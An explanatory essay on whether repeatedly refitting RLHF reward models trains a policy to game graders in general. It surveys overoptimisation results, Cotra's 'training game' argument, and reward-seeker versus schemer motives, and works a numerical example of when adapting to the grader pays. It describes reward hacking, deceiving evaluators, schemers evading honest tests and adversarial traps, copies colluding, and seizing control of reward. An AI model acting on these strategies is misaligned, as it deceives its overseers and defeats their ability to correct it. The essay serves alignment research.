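# Does Repeatedly Refitting a Reward Model Teach a Policy to Game Graders in General?

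## What is a refitted reward model, and why do developers refit?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call the language model the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Here the situations are prompts and the actions are answers.

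A grader is anything that scores the policy's outputs. It can be a reward model, a person, a suite of software tests, or another language model that marks answers against a rubric (a written list of criteria).

Graders make mistakes, and a policy in training tends to find them. Developers who notice this often refit the reward model, which means they collect fresh comparisons of the policy's latest outputs and train the reward model again. They hope that once a trick no longer gets a high reward, the policy will go back to doing the task. But a policy trained against one corrected grader after another might instead become good at exploiting graders in general.

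### The three steps of RLHF

Developers usually start with a model already trained to imitate good example answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) divides the rest of the procedure into collecting preferences, training the reward model and optimising the policy.

To collect preferences, developers show a labeller two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. People find this much easier than writing an ideal answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from a public dataset called PRISM. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The labeller preferred the second answer, which is more up to date and also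 much longer. A reward model cannot determine from this pair alone which of those properties led to the preference.

The reward model $r$ takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a single number, the score $r(x,y)$. Developers commonly build it from a pretrained language model by replacing the final layer with one that produces a number instead of text. To connect scores with labellers' choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

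$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a labeller who sees prompt $x$ prefers answer $y_w$ (the winner) to answer $y_l$ (the loser). If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A one-point lead for $y_w$ raises it to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a single score has no meaning on its own, and adding ten points to every answer would change nothing.

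In the last step the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the starting point:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $R$ is the reward that training maximises, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is that probability for the starting model, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy is ten times as likely as the starting model to give an answer, the penalty for that answer is $2.3\lambda$. The term is called the "KL penalty" because the average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs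 from another.

### Overoptimisation

The reward model is an estimate fitted to a limited sample of choices. If a policy is optimised hard enough against it, the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. This stage of training is called overoptimisation. Observing it requires knowing the true quality, and asking people to judge every stage of every training run is expensive.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labelling by using a reward model to produce the labels. They called this 6-billion-parameter model the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. As they optimised policies against the proxies, they also measured the gold score. The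 proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

They also found a formula for the curve. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Under reinforcement learning the gold score follows, to a good approximation,

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. The larger $\beta$ is, the sooner the curve turns. A little calculus puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and the return to zero at $e$ times that distance, so a policy that travels about 2.7 times as far as it should have done loses the whole gain. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. The KL penalty was less help than one might expect: in this set-up it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training earlier.

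A gold model's labels are consistent, but human annotators typically agree with one another only 60 to 75% of the time. To simulate this disagreement, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with openly available models and flipped a quarter of the labels. Policies still overoptimised single reward models, and a KL penalty large enough to prevent this also removed a good part of the improvement.

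The problem persists in larger models. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write short stories and, separately, to act as a clinical counsellor. They had no gold model, so they estimated quality using outside benchmarks. In both tasks, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark score peaked and then declined. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for.

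### Why the reward model fails, and what a refit changes

A reward model learns from the answers that labellers saw. Optimisation then changes which answers the policy gives, and many of the new ones were rare or absent in the training pairs. As Liu and colleagues point out, a reward model that is accurate on the old pairs may still misjudge the new answers. Training makes this worse by pushing the policy towards the highest-scoring answers, which include the ones that the reward model overrates most.

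Answer length is the standard example, and Gao and colleagues use it themselves. Suppose that in the first batch of comparisons, the longer answer nearly always contained more information. The reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality, which is a good rule for that batch. The policy then learns to make its answers look thorough by restating the question, adding unnecessary caveats and closing with a summary. No labeller has yet compared two answers with the same content where one is three times as long, so nothing in the data contradicts the reward model's rule. Gao and colleagues had seen very long answers like these in other experiments.

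A refit supplies the missing comparisons. Developers sample answers from the policy that has learned to pad and ask labellers to compare them. When a concise answer is paired with a padded one, labellers choose the concise one. The developers add these choices to the old data and train a new reward model, which now gives padded answers lower scores. They then optimise the policy against the new model, which completes one round of the process.

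*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes running this loop at Anthropic roughly once a week. The team had seen the need for it in an experiment where they split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against the first model while tracking its score on the second. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model scored the policy higher than the second did, so part of the policy's gain came from quirks of the first model. To fix this, the team collected comparisons on the best current policies, mixed them with the existing data and trained everything again.

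The weekly loop seems to have worked, at least on Bai and colleagues' measure. In a controlled experiment, they trained one policy with about 44,000 comparisons from early models, and another with a dataset of the same size that drew a third of its comparisons from the weekly loop. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Bai and colleagues trained a new policy in every round, so a trick that one policy learned could not carry over to the next through its weights. Tricks can carry over this way when developers continue training the old policy.

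*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a reason to expect little from collecting more comparisons at the outset instead of refitting. Using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, they increased the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and found that the best achievable gold score grew very slowly, in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. If the achievable gain is simply proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by about 40%. However, all their comparisons came from the starting policy. They leave to future work the case where developers choose new comparisons as training goes on, which is what happens in refitting.

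Gao and colleagues did work out what their own formula implies for it, though they ran no experiment. Split a training run that covers distance $d$ into $k$ equal stretches, refit before each, and let every stretch start afresh on the curve. The final gold score becomes

$$d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

which is $\beta d \log k$ more than without refits. The returns diminish quickly, since going from 10 stretches to 100 adds only as much as going from 1 to 10. And refits leave $\alpha$ alone, along with whatever part of the loss comes from ordinary noise in the scores. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from one refit to the next. That is a large assumption if the policy is learning something about graders in the meantime. (Wolf and colleagues later ran the loop for four rounds with a gold model, and overoptimisation shrank without disappearing.)

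Developers patch other graders in similar ways. Baldo and colleagues had a language model read the policy's outputs during training and write a penalty for each new bad habit. A judge model then applied the penalties to every answer. In coding, *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes agents that obtained the reference solution instead of solving the problem, in some cases by searching the code repository's history. The developers' fixes included cutting off general network access. This case has no reward model, but a corrected grader again replaces the one the policy had learned to exploit, which raises the same question about what the policy learns from the change.

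### What the policy may learn

Go back to the padded answers and suppose that the refit has done its job, so that padding no longer pays.

One possible outcome is repair, in which the policy after the refit does what the developers intended and gives each question the length it needs, even where no grader checks. The condition about unchecked places has to be demanding because almost any competent policy would answer concisely under a grader that punishes padding.

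Alternatively, the policy may drop the padding and pick up another habit that the new reward model overrates. Such a habit is a grader-specific exploit, meaning an output pattern that one grader overrates and its successors do not. Refitting can then go on for a long time, correcting one exploit after another, with none of them much use against the next grader. Baldo and colleagues report a similar result. In the counselling task, they listed the policy's bad habits, such as opening replies with "Okay", and built about 15,000 new training pairs that penalized those habits. They then retrained the reward model on these pairs and the original 30,000 or so. A policy trained against the new model exploited it too, mostly through different habits. The original preferences came from psychologists, but the researchers built the new pairs from the judge's verdicts and the old reward model's scores,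 so errors in either could have passed into the new model.

General gaming means that the policy has a strategy for scoring well whatever the developers intended, and that strategy carries over to new graders. This can happen in two different ways.

One is a fixed strategy that exploits a shared error, meaning a mistake that survives every refit because it comes from the labellers or the labelling method. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it. If the people watching cannot see the difference, more of their judgements will not help, and every new reward model will have the same flaw. The same would hold for a chatbot whose labellers cannot check its facts and reward it for sounding sure. A gold-model experiment cannot detect this kind of error, because the gold model's scores are correct by definition.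 The policy can carry out the strategy by doing the same thing every time, without representing the grader at all.

The other is a policy that works out what the current grader rewards and supplies it. It lengthens or shortens its answers depending on whether it believes the grader favours or penalises length. Acting on such beliefs about the grader is called reward-seeking, and whether real models do it is an empirical question. A refit against padding would give this policy a reason to write concise answers for as long as it believed the new grader was scoring them. During training, those answers could look exactly like the answers of a policy whose padding habit the refit had removed.

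## Why might refitting favour a policy that games any grader?

There is an argument that repeated refits favour a policy that tracks the grader over one that does what the developers intended. It has four premises:

1. Each refit lowers the reward for the exploits that developers have found.
2. Every new grader still has some flaw that a policy can exploit.
3. A policy that tracks what the grader rewards keeps its own reward high when the grader changes.
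4. Training strengthens whatever keeps earning reward.

If all four hold, a long series of refits gradually weakens the policy's use of each particular exploit and strengthens its tendency to find out what the current grader rewards.

A policy that simply does the task should also score well after a refit, because each correction should bring the grader closer to what the developers intended. It scores lower than a grader-tracking policy only where the grader is still wrong and the grader-tracking policy exploits the error. The advantage of gaming the grader therefore depends on the remaining flaws and on how often a policy can recognise them.

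### Who would reject which premise

A refit lowers the reward for exploits that labellers can see. This argument does not cover errors that labellers share with the reward model, as with the robotic hand, because a policy can keep exploiting them without tracking the grader.

More people dispute the premise that some flaw always remains. Researchers who work on scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people judge work they could not judge alone, hope to remove the flaws. In debate, one such method, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a judge picks the winner. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research non-profit FAR AI, predicts instead that "helpers", its term for machine learning systems that train or check the main one, will be vulnerable to exploitation. In ratings it describes as subjective, it gives a high risk to both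 reinforcement learning on a learned reward model and scalable oversight. It rates imitation learning as less risky, because a model that copies examples has little incentive to exploit a helper.

Overoptimisation also supports the premise. Westover and Khandelwal note in an essay for Redwood Research that researchers limit the number of training steps against a fixed reward model to keep the policy from finding the reward model's flaws. A refit gives them a new reward model and presumably a new limit.

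Joshua Clymer gives a reason to doubt that a grader-tracking policy keeps its reward. If such a policy padded its answers to suit the old grader, it loses reward at the refit like any other policy that pads, at least until it adapts. In *Does training against misalignment remove it?*, Clymer (2025) expects that training against misbehaviour that developers catch will remove it in general. He hypothesises that "propensities flip faster than capabilities", meaning that training would change what the model is inclined to do sooner than it would make the model better at cheating. He offered this in a project proposal as something to test, and wrote that strong results could make him notably more or less pessimistic.

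The alignment researcher Alex Turner would dispute that reward teaches a policy to track its grader, since reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and these need not include any thought about reward. Other critics think that honesty comes more naturally to a trained model, and that training could favour it even if it earned slightly less reward. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, responded to the second group in the essay that set out much of the argument.

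### Cotra's training game

In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, using reinforcement learning on human feedback and automatic scores across a wide range of tasks. She assumes that Magma builds the most powerful model it can, that this method is enough to produce a model capable of advancing frontier science, and that Magma takes only the obvious safety measures. She does not claim that all of this is true, but uses the assumptions to ask what the obvious measures achieve on their own.

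She argues that Alex would understand its own training very well, because it would have read about machine learning, written training code and seen a great deal of human feedback. This is part of what she calls situational awareness. She compares Alex to an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marks. People make systematic mistakes when they judge work, so Alex will sometimes get more reward by exploiting a mistake than by being honest. For example, if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s and Alex had discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably have got more reward by hiding the discovery than by reporting it.

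She expects Alex to learn the strategy of "playing the training game". Alex makes its behaviour look as good as possible to the researchers, and knowingly disregards what they want whenever doing so earns more reward.

When researchers at Magma catch Alex deceiving someone, they add training cases that give it a chance to deceive, or tell evaluators to penalise deception more heavily. They then train Alex again and test it on held-out cases. Refitting a reward model is one version of this routine. In Cold Takes' *Appendices*, a companion page on the same blog, Cotra goes through the possible fixes and concludes that each one changes how Alex is trained but still leaves it with a reason to game the training.

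One of the fixes closely resembles a series of refits. Alex answers questions from nine-year-olds while twelve-year-olds judge its honesty, then talks to the twelve-year-olds while fifteen-year-olds judge, and so on. Cotra expects Alex to work out that Magma cannot keep finding better-informed people forever, rather than learn, as one might hope, that somebody better informed is always watching and honesty is the safe choice. Alex could then behave as if the best evaluators Magma can hire were judging every answer, and it would still be rewarded for misleading them wherever they are wrong.

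Magma could also vary the evaluators, since people with different biases make different mistakes. Cotra grants that Alex might often be less manipulative if it could not tell who was judging. However, it could look for clues about the evaluator in each task, and some tactics, such as flattery, work on nearly everyone. Variety could even make things worse, because a few fixed habits may earn most of the available reward on narrow tasks but fail more often when tasks and judges keep changing. Alex would then gain more by working out how to get a high reward each time. Repeated refitting also changes the judge, though more slowly, so it could have the same effect.

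In adversarial training, researchers build situations that tempt the model to misbehave and penalise it if it does. Magma might let Alex find an apparent way to hack the website where evaluators enter their scores. After enough of these traps, Alex would become suspicious of such opportunities, and Cotra thinks it would take fewer of them. But if Alex discovered a security hole that depends on facts about hardware that nobody at Magma knows, it could be fairly sure that Magma did not plant the hole as a test.

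The remaining fix is what people usually mean by "training out" a behaviour. Magma finds that Alex lied to an evaluator, changes the reward for that case to a large negative number, and trains on the new value. Alex might learn never to lie, but Cotra thinks it would more likely learn not to lie when someone could plausibly find out later and revise the reward. Alex would then try to maximise whatever reward remains on record after all the revisions.

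Cotra concedes that an honest policy and a game-playing policy can expect the same reward if the training data contain no situation in which Alex could realise that dishonesty would earn more. She thinks developers would find this condition very hard to meet with a model that knows important things they do not. Even if they met it, reward would not favour the honest policy, so some other tendency of the training process would determine which policy emerged. She suspects gaming would still be more likely, but does not defend that claim in the essay.

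Developers may be able to shrink gaming's reward advantage without fixing the grader. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training to exploit the grader, so a model that follows instructions can earn the same reward as one that games. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Alex Mallen finds the method promising but worries that it draws the model's attention to the idea of protecting its goals from training, an idea that a model with a hidden goal would also use in its reasoning.

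The critics who think honesty comes naturally argue that lying takes effort, because a liar has to keep track of both the truth and the lie. Alex might also learn an aversion to clever tricks early on, when it is bad at them and researchers catch it. It could keep that aversion later, just as most adults who learned not to steal as children do not look for chances to shoplift. Cotra accepts that such an effect could possibly decide the outcome if honesty and deception were almost equally favoured, but doubts that it would survive a consistent reward for deception. She adds that Alex may never go through a naive early stage, because it could have read many papers on reinforcement learning before its own training began. Some researchers also argue that neural networks have often generalised better than theory predicted. Cotra interprets this as surprising success at getting a high reward, and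 she worries about cases where bad behaviour gets a high reward.

She also describes evidence that would shift her view. Researchers would first show that a model can recognise red, then reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead. If they could do this many times in different domains, they would show that they understand where training fails to find the best-rewarded behaviour. They would then have some basis for confidence that training will not find gaming.

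Cotra makes a better case about what training incentivises than about what it produces. She says training incentivises a behaviour if that behaviour would earn more reward than the alternatives, and she treats whether training would produce it as a separate question. She believes it would in Alex's case. But in 2022 she thought existing models lacked the creativity and situational awareness to play the training game, so she could learn little from experiments on them.

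### Beliefs and aims

A later form of the argument is that refitting may correct a policy's beliefs about the grader without weakening its aim to score well. Suppose a policy pads its answers because it aims for a high score and believes that long answers score well. After the refit, padded answers score badly. Training can reduce the padding by weakening the aim or by correcting the belief. If only the belief changes, the policy writes concise answers and its reward recovers, but it still aims for a high score and could exploit a flaw in the next grader.

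Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that training against misbehaviour may update only the model's beliefs about what earns reward and leave its underlying preferences unchanged.

Mallen expects a policy whose main goal is to score well to adapt to a new grader after very little training, because it mostly has to learn what now earns reward and can reason out the rest. If it trusts its prompt, a description of the new scoring rule might be enough. He suggests that developers could therefore introduce better scoring towards the end of training, especially for work on AI safety, and the policy would quickly start producing work that meets the new standard, though he does not suggest that this would align it.

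Cotra's argument about incentives does not depend on any of this, because gaming can earn more reward whatever goes on inside the policy. The belief-change version also makes a claim about where a correction takes effect, which conflicts with Clymer's hypothesis that training quickly reverses the inclination itself. This is hard to settle from first principles, because gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts the network, can change any of the weights that contributed to a penalised answer, and in this example both the aim and the belief contributed. The belief-change reading is most plausible for a policy that represents the grader's preferences clearly enough for a small change there to fix its behaviour. It does not apply if the padding was only a habit, because then there was no belief to correct.

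### Which motives would follow a new grader?

So far the policy has sought a high score for its own sake, but it could also seek one as a means to a further goal. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* calls both cases training-gaming, which means aiming at reward during training. The first kind is terminal training-gaming and the second is instrumental. Cotra gives the example of a model whose goal is to discover all the secrets of the universe. It has a better chance if the future contains more models like it, and a high reward makes that more likely. Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to cover both motives.

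In 2025 Mallen and his colleague Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model, a way of comparing motives. They consider "cognitive patterns", pieces of computation inside the policy that drive its actions. A pattern is fit if the actions it drives during training give it influence on the model developers eventually deploy. One can then ask which patterns do most to cause their own selection.

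To answer this they draw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In the padding example, one path through such a graph would be:

long answer → high score → high reward → training strengthens the pattern → the pattern influences the deployed model → long-term consequences, such as power

A pattern may aim at any point on this path. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), also by Mallen, describes three families of motive that differ in where they aim:

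- Fitness-seekers aim at influence on the deployed model, or at something that comes shortly before it, such as reward.
- Schemers aim at something that comes after it, such as long-term power, and seek influence as a means.
- Kludges are collections of motives that aim at things further back, such as long answers, and together happen to earn a high reward.

A kludge need not involve any thought about graders. For example, Højmark and colleagues mention that a coding model might simply have learned to mark difficult tests to be skipped.

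A policy whose goal is to do the task as intended also aims at a point early on the path. It is as fit as the others only if honest work gets as much reward as gaming, which is again Cotra's condition for a tie.

Members of all three families can earn close to the maximum reward, so something other than reward has to determine which one emerges. Mallen suggests that simpler motives may have an advantage. Training may reinforce a narrow habit in fewer situations than a single goal that applies everywhere. A changing grader could add to this advantage, because each refit breaks part of the kludge and training has to replace it, while a fitness-seeker or a schemer can keep its motive and change its answers. But if training repairs the kludge quickly, the added advantage may be too small to matter. The model does not specify how quickly that happens.

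Fitness-seekers also differ among themselves. One kind wants a high reward on the current episode, which is the set of actions that share a reward. Another cares only about the return on its current action:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1, where lower values make later rewards count for less. Developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of an episode. With $\gamma = 1$, every action then has the same return, and the two kinds of fitness-seeker behave identically. A third kind, the deployment influence-seeker, aims to be the pattern that guides the model's behaviour after release, and would give up reward if a high reward made that less likely.

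### Why refits do not separate reward-seekers from schemers

After the refit against padding, a terminal reward-seeker and a schemer would both learn that concise answers score higher. The reward-seeker would write them because it wants the score, and the schemer because developers might retrain or discard a policy that scores badly. Both would get the same reward for the same answers. The same would happen at each later refit, so however many graders the developers try, the rewards would not favour one motive over the other.

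Cotra similarly argues that even a model that wanted to help people would have to play the training game, or training would push it away from that goal. By the end of training, it would behave the same as a model with a quite different goal.

Training may also favour one motive for other reasons. A schemer needs an extra piece of reasoning, which is that it seeks reward only because this serves its long-term goal and should stop when it no longer does. Mallen points out that if training never makes use of this reasoning, it might disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker. However, developers also inspect their models before releasing them. Thinking about what happens later is of some use to a model that has to pass inspection, so the reasoning may survive.

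The way developers respond to exploits could also favour schemers. A reward-seeker that cares only about the current episode has little reason to pass up an exploit that developers will discover next month, but a schemer does, because it could lose its influence when the exploit is discovered. Developers who keep correcting the model until they stop finding exploits will therefore tend to remove the less cautious motives. Mallen warns that repeated selection against observed misbehaviour favours influence-seekers and schemers, and may also produce reward-seekers that are better at concealment. Similarly, Cotra expects that penalising a model for a failed attempt to take control would probably make it more patient. So even if refits reward both motives equally, the developers' decision about when to stop refitting could favour schemers.

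### Why the motive matters

A reward-seeker and a schemer would behave differently once they had a real opportunity to act on their motives. Mallen considers reward-seekers safer, partly because developers can easily satisfy them with a high score, whereas a schemer's goal may require control over much of the world. Reward-seekers are also selfish, so a copy monitoring another copy would report its misbehaviour if reporting earned reward, but two schemers with the same long-term goal might cover for each other.

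A reward-seeker is also more likely than a schemer to reveal itself. Mallen describes an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control over its own training in an isolated environment. In theory, a reward-seeker would set its reward to the maximum, even if it knew the developers would then not release it. A schemer would be more likely to decline, to avoid detection. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and developers who trained the model on the results might just teach it that such offers are false.

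Reward-seekers can still do a lot of harm. They try to do well only where someone might check, which is a serious problem if developers rely on them for safety research. Mallen calls the result "Potemkin work". He thinks research on making models more capable would suffer less, because it is easier to test whether an idea worked with experiments and benchmarks. Another AI system could also manipulate reward-seekers by promising them reward for their help. And a powerful enough reward-seeker might conclude that seizing control of its reward was more reliable than leaving it to people. A kludge is probably less dangerous than a reward-seeker, because habits that training has tuned to familiar situations may not add up to a competent plan in an unfamiliar one.

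How a reward-seeker would behave without a grader is less clear. According to Mallen, it might always act as if it were in training. Training could favour this, because a policy that stops pursuing reward when it predicts no grading will lose reward whenever that prediction is wrong. A policy that always acts as if it were in training could behave well even where nobody checks, and developers might easily mistake it for a repaired one. Alternatively, the policy might fall back on its other motives, which could be good or bad. Mallen expects real models to have a mixture.

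Mallen still finds the behavioral selection model useful for short- to medium-term predictions, but he has since acknowledged that it has important omissions. It leaves out many of the particular ways a motive can arise, as well as the effect of an AI's own reflection, which he thinks might turn out to be the main cause of its motives. He compares this with humans, where culture accounts for much that natural selection does not. He expects AI motives to keep changing after release as models gain memory, communicate with other copies and continue learning.

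That matters even if refitting has produced a fairly harmless reward-seeker. Mallen worries about a case in which a single copy picks up an ambitious goal while working on a difficult task and passes it on to other copies through shared memory. A model with a long-term goal has a reason to spread it that a model seeking reward on its current task mostly lacks.

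## Which strategies keep their reward when the grader changes?

A refit lowers the reward for some ways of gaming a grader and leaves others untouched. To see which ones, it helps to split the score that a grader gives to an answer into three parts:

$$r_k(y) = r^*(y) + b(y) + e_k(y)$$

Here $k$ numbers the graders in the order the policy encounters them, and $r^*(y)$ is the true quality of answer $y$. The shared error $b(y)$ is the amount by which every grader in the series misjudges $y$, and $e_k(y)$ is any further error by grader $k$. In the padding example, the first reward model had a large $e_1$ for padded answers, and the refit removed it. The robotic hand that only appears to grasp the ball has a large $b$ because the people watching make the same mistake every time.

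The formula is a bookkeeping device, not a published theorem. One could draw the line between $b$ and $e_k$ differently, for instance by counting an exploit that works on one grader in four as a small shared error. This would not change the results below, which depend only on total scores. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses a similar split for several judges that score the same answer at once.

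### An example with four graders

Suppose four graders score a policy in turn, and the policy can choose among five kinds of answer. One is honest, and another exploits an error all four graders share. The other three each exploit a flaw found in only one of the first three graders. The fourth grader has no such flaw.

| Strategy | True quality | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 | Grader 4 | Mean score |
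|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Shared error | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| First exploit | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.25 |
| Second exploit | 3 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 4.25 |
| Third exploit | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 4.25 |
| Best answer for each grader | 3.25 on average | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7.75 − *c* |

A policy that keeps using the first exploit does very well until the first refit, but it earns less than an honest policy over the whole series. A policy that exploits the shared error earns 7 throughout without changing its behaviour.

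The last row shows a policy that adapts to the grader. It uses the matching exploit on each of the first three graders and the shared error on the fourth. It loses $c$ points of reward because it has to work out which grader it faces. It might lose them through wrong guesses, or through effort that could have gone into the answer. If $c$ is small, this policy gets the highest reward, but the true quality of its answers averages 3.25, compared with 6 for the honest policy.

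### When adapting pays

With $K$ graders, a policy that gives the same kind of answer $y$ to all of them earns the mean of $r_k(y)$ over the graders. The best fixed strategy is the one with the highest mean. An adapting policy takes the highest score available from each grader and pays the cost. Adapting therefore pays when

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_y r_k(y) \; - \; c \;\; > \;\; \max_y \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(y)$$

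In the example, this means $7.75 - c > 7$, so adapting pays if it costs less than 0.75.

If adapting carried no penalty, it would never do worse than a fixed strategy, because it could give each grader the answer that scores highest with that grader. The two strategies could earn the same reward only if one answer were best for every grader. Decision theorists call the difference in expected reward, before any penalty, the expected value of perfect information, which here means knowing which grader is in use.

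Knowing which grader it has can help the policy only if the $e_k$ terms are not all zero. If they are all zero, every grader gives the same scores, so the same answer always comes top. A shared error can still reward gaming in that case, but the policy would game every grader in the same way.

The larger the shared error from the labellers' blind spot, the less a policy gains from knowing its grader and adapting to it. Suppose the shared-error answer scores $s$ instead of 7, with $s$ between 6 and 8. The best fixed strategy then earns $s$, and adapting earns $(8+8+8+s)/4$ before subtracting the penalty for adapting. The gap between them is $6 - \tfrac{3}{4}s$, which falls from 1.5 at $s = 6$ to zero at $s = 8$.

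Removing flaws from the example shows the same pattern:

| Graders with an exploit of their own | Shared error | Best fixed strategy | Adapting, before the cost | Adapting pays if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of four | Yes | Shared error, 7 | 7.75 | *c* < 0.75 |
| Three of four | No | Honesty, 6 | 7.5 | *c* < 1.5 |
| One of four | Yes | Shared error, 7 | 7.25 | *c* < 0.25 |
| One of four | No | Honesty, 6 | 6.5 | *c* < 0.5 |
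| None | Yes | Shared error, 7 | 7 | Never |
| None | No | Honesty, 6 | 6 | Never |

In the last row, no strategy earns more reward than honesty. An adapting policy would also answer honestly there, and it would earn the same reward if adapting carried no penalty. Cotra thought developers would find this case very hard to bring about.

In every row, the gain from adapting equals the share of graders with their own exploit, multiplied by the margin by which that exploit beats the best fixed strategy. The argument for general gaming therefore holds only if refits keep introducing new exploits. Suppose developers refit 16 more times after the four graders in the original example, and none of the new graders has its own exploit. Only three of the 20 graders then have one, and adapting is worthwhile only if the penalty for it is less than 0.15. If each refit instead removes one exploit and introduces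 another, the share stays high however many refits there are.

### What the condition assumes

The condition assumes that the policy can tell which grader it faces, and whether real models can do this is an open question. An uncertain policy has less to gain. If it assigns probability $p$ to facing grader 1, the first exploit has an expected score of $8p + 3(1-p)$, or $3 + 5p$. This beats the shared-error answer only if $p$ is above 80%. Without the shared error, the exploit would only have to beat the honest answer, which requires $p$ above 60%. A policy with no information about its grader can only choose a fixed strategy, so a shared error is the safest one to exploit.

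The condition also averages over all the graders, as if the policy trained on them in random order during one run. That is accurate when developers draw a grader at random for each prompt. In ordinary refitting, though, the policy trains on one grader for a long time before moving to the next, so training can teach it the new exploit. Suppose a policy spends a fraction $f$ of each stage still using the old exploit, which earns 3 points, and the rest using the new one, which earns 8. It averages $8 - 5f$ on the flawed graders, compared with $8 - c$ for a policy that works out which grader it faces. The second policy scores higher only if $c$ is less than $5f$. If relearning takes a tenth of each stage, $c$ must be below 0.5, and if it takes a hundredth, $c$ must be below 0.05.

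Fast relearning therefore removes most of the reward for tracking the grader. If developers start from a fresh policy in each round, as Bai and colleagues did, each policy is trained against only one grader, so the condition has no effect.

### What ensembles reveal about shared errors

The example assumes a shared error. One way to look for real shared errors is to study ensembles, which are groups of reward models whose scores developers combine. If each member made independent mistakes, averaging enough members would cancel them and leave something close to true quality. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) helps explain why this works by proving that if a proxy reward is close enough to the true reward on the starting model's answers, the gains from optimising it carry over to the true reward. But averaging cancels only the independent errors $e_k$, so the shared error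 $b$ remains and the combined score approaches $r^* + b$.

The first results, from 2023, were encouraging. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty from the average when the models disagreed. They first tested these rules with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Taking the lowest score and penalising disagreement both showed no overoptimisation, even at $n$ = 12,500, but the plain average did overoptimise when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

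Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a KL penalty, but 0.01 was enough, whereas a single reward model needed 0.2. When the policy was trained against the plain average with clean labels, the variance among the five scores almost tripled, as would be expected if the policy was drifting towards answers that only some of the reward models overrated.

Most of the error in that experiment therefore seems to have been specific to individual reward models. However, the labels came from a gold model, so they didn't contain the mistakes that human labellers share. The reward models also stayed fixed throughout, and Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles would help as much when developers refit the models.

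Later that year, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a more negative conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using human preference data. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds. For each task, they then made five reward models from each language model. The 25 reward models per task and size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Optimising a policy against one reward model did not reliably raise its score under another trained on the same preferences. So even a change of random seed can produce substantial grader-specific errors.

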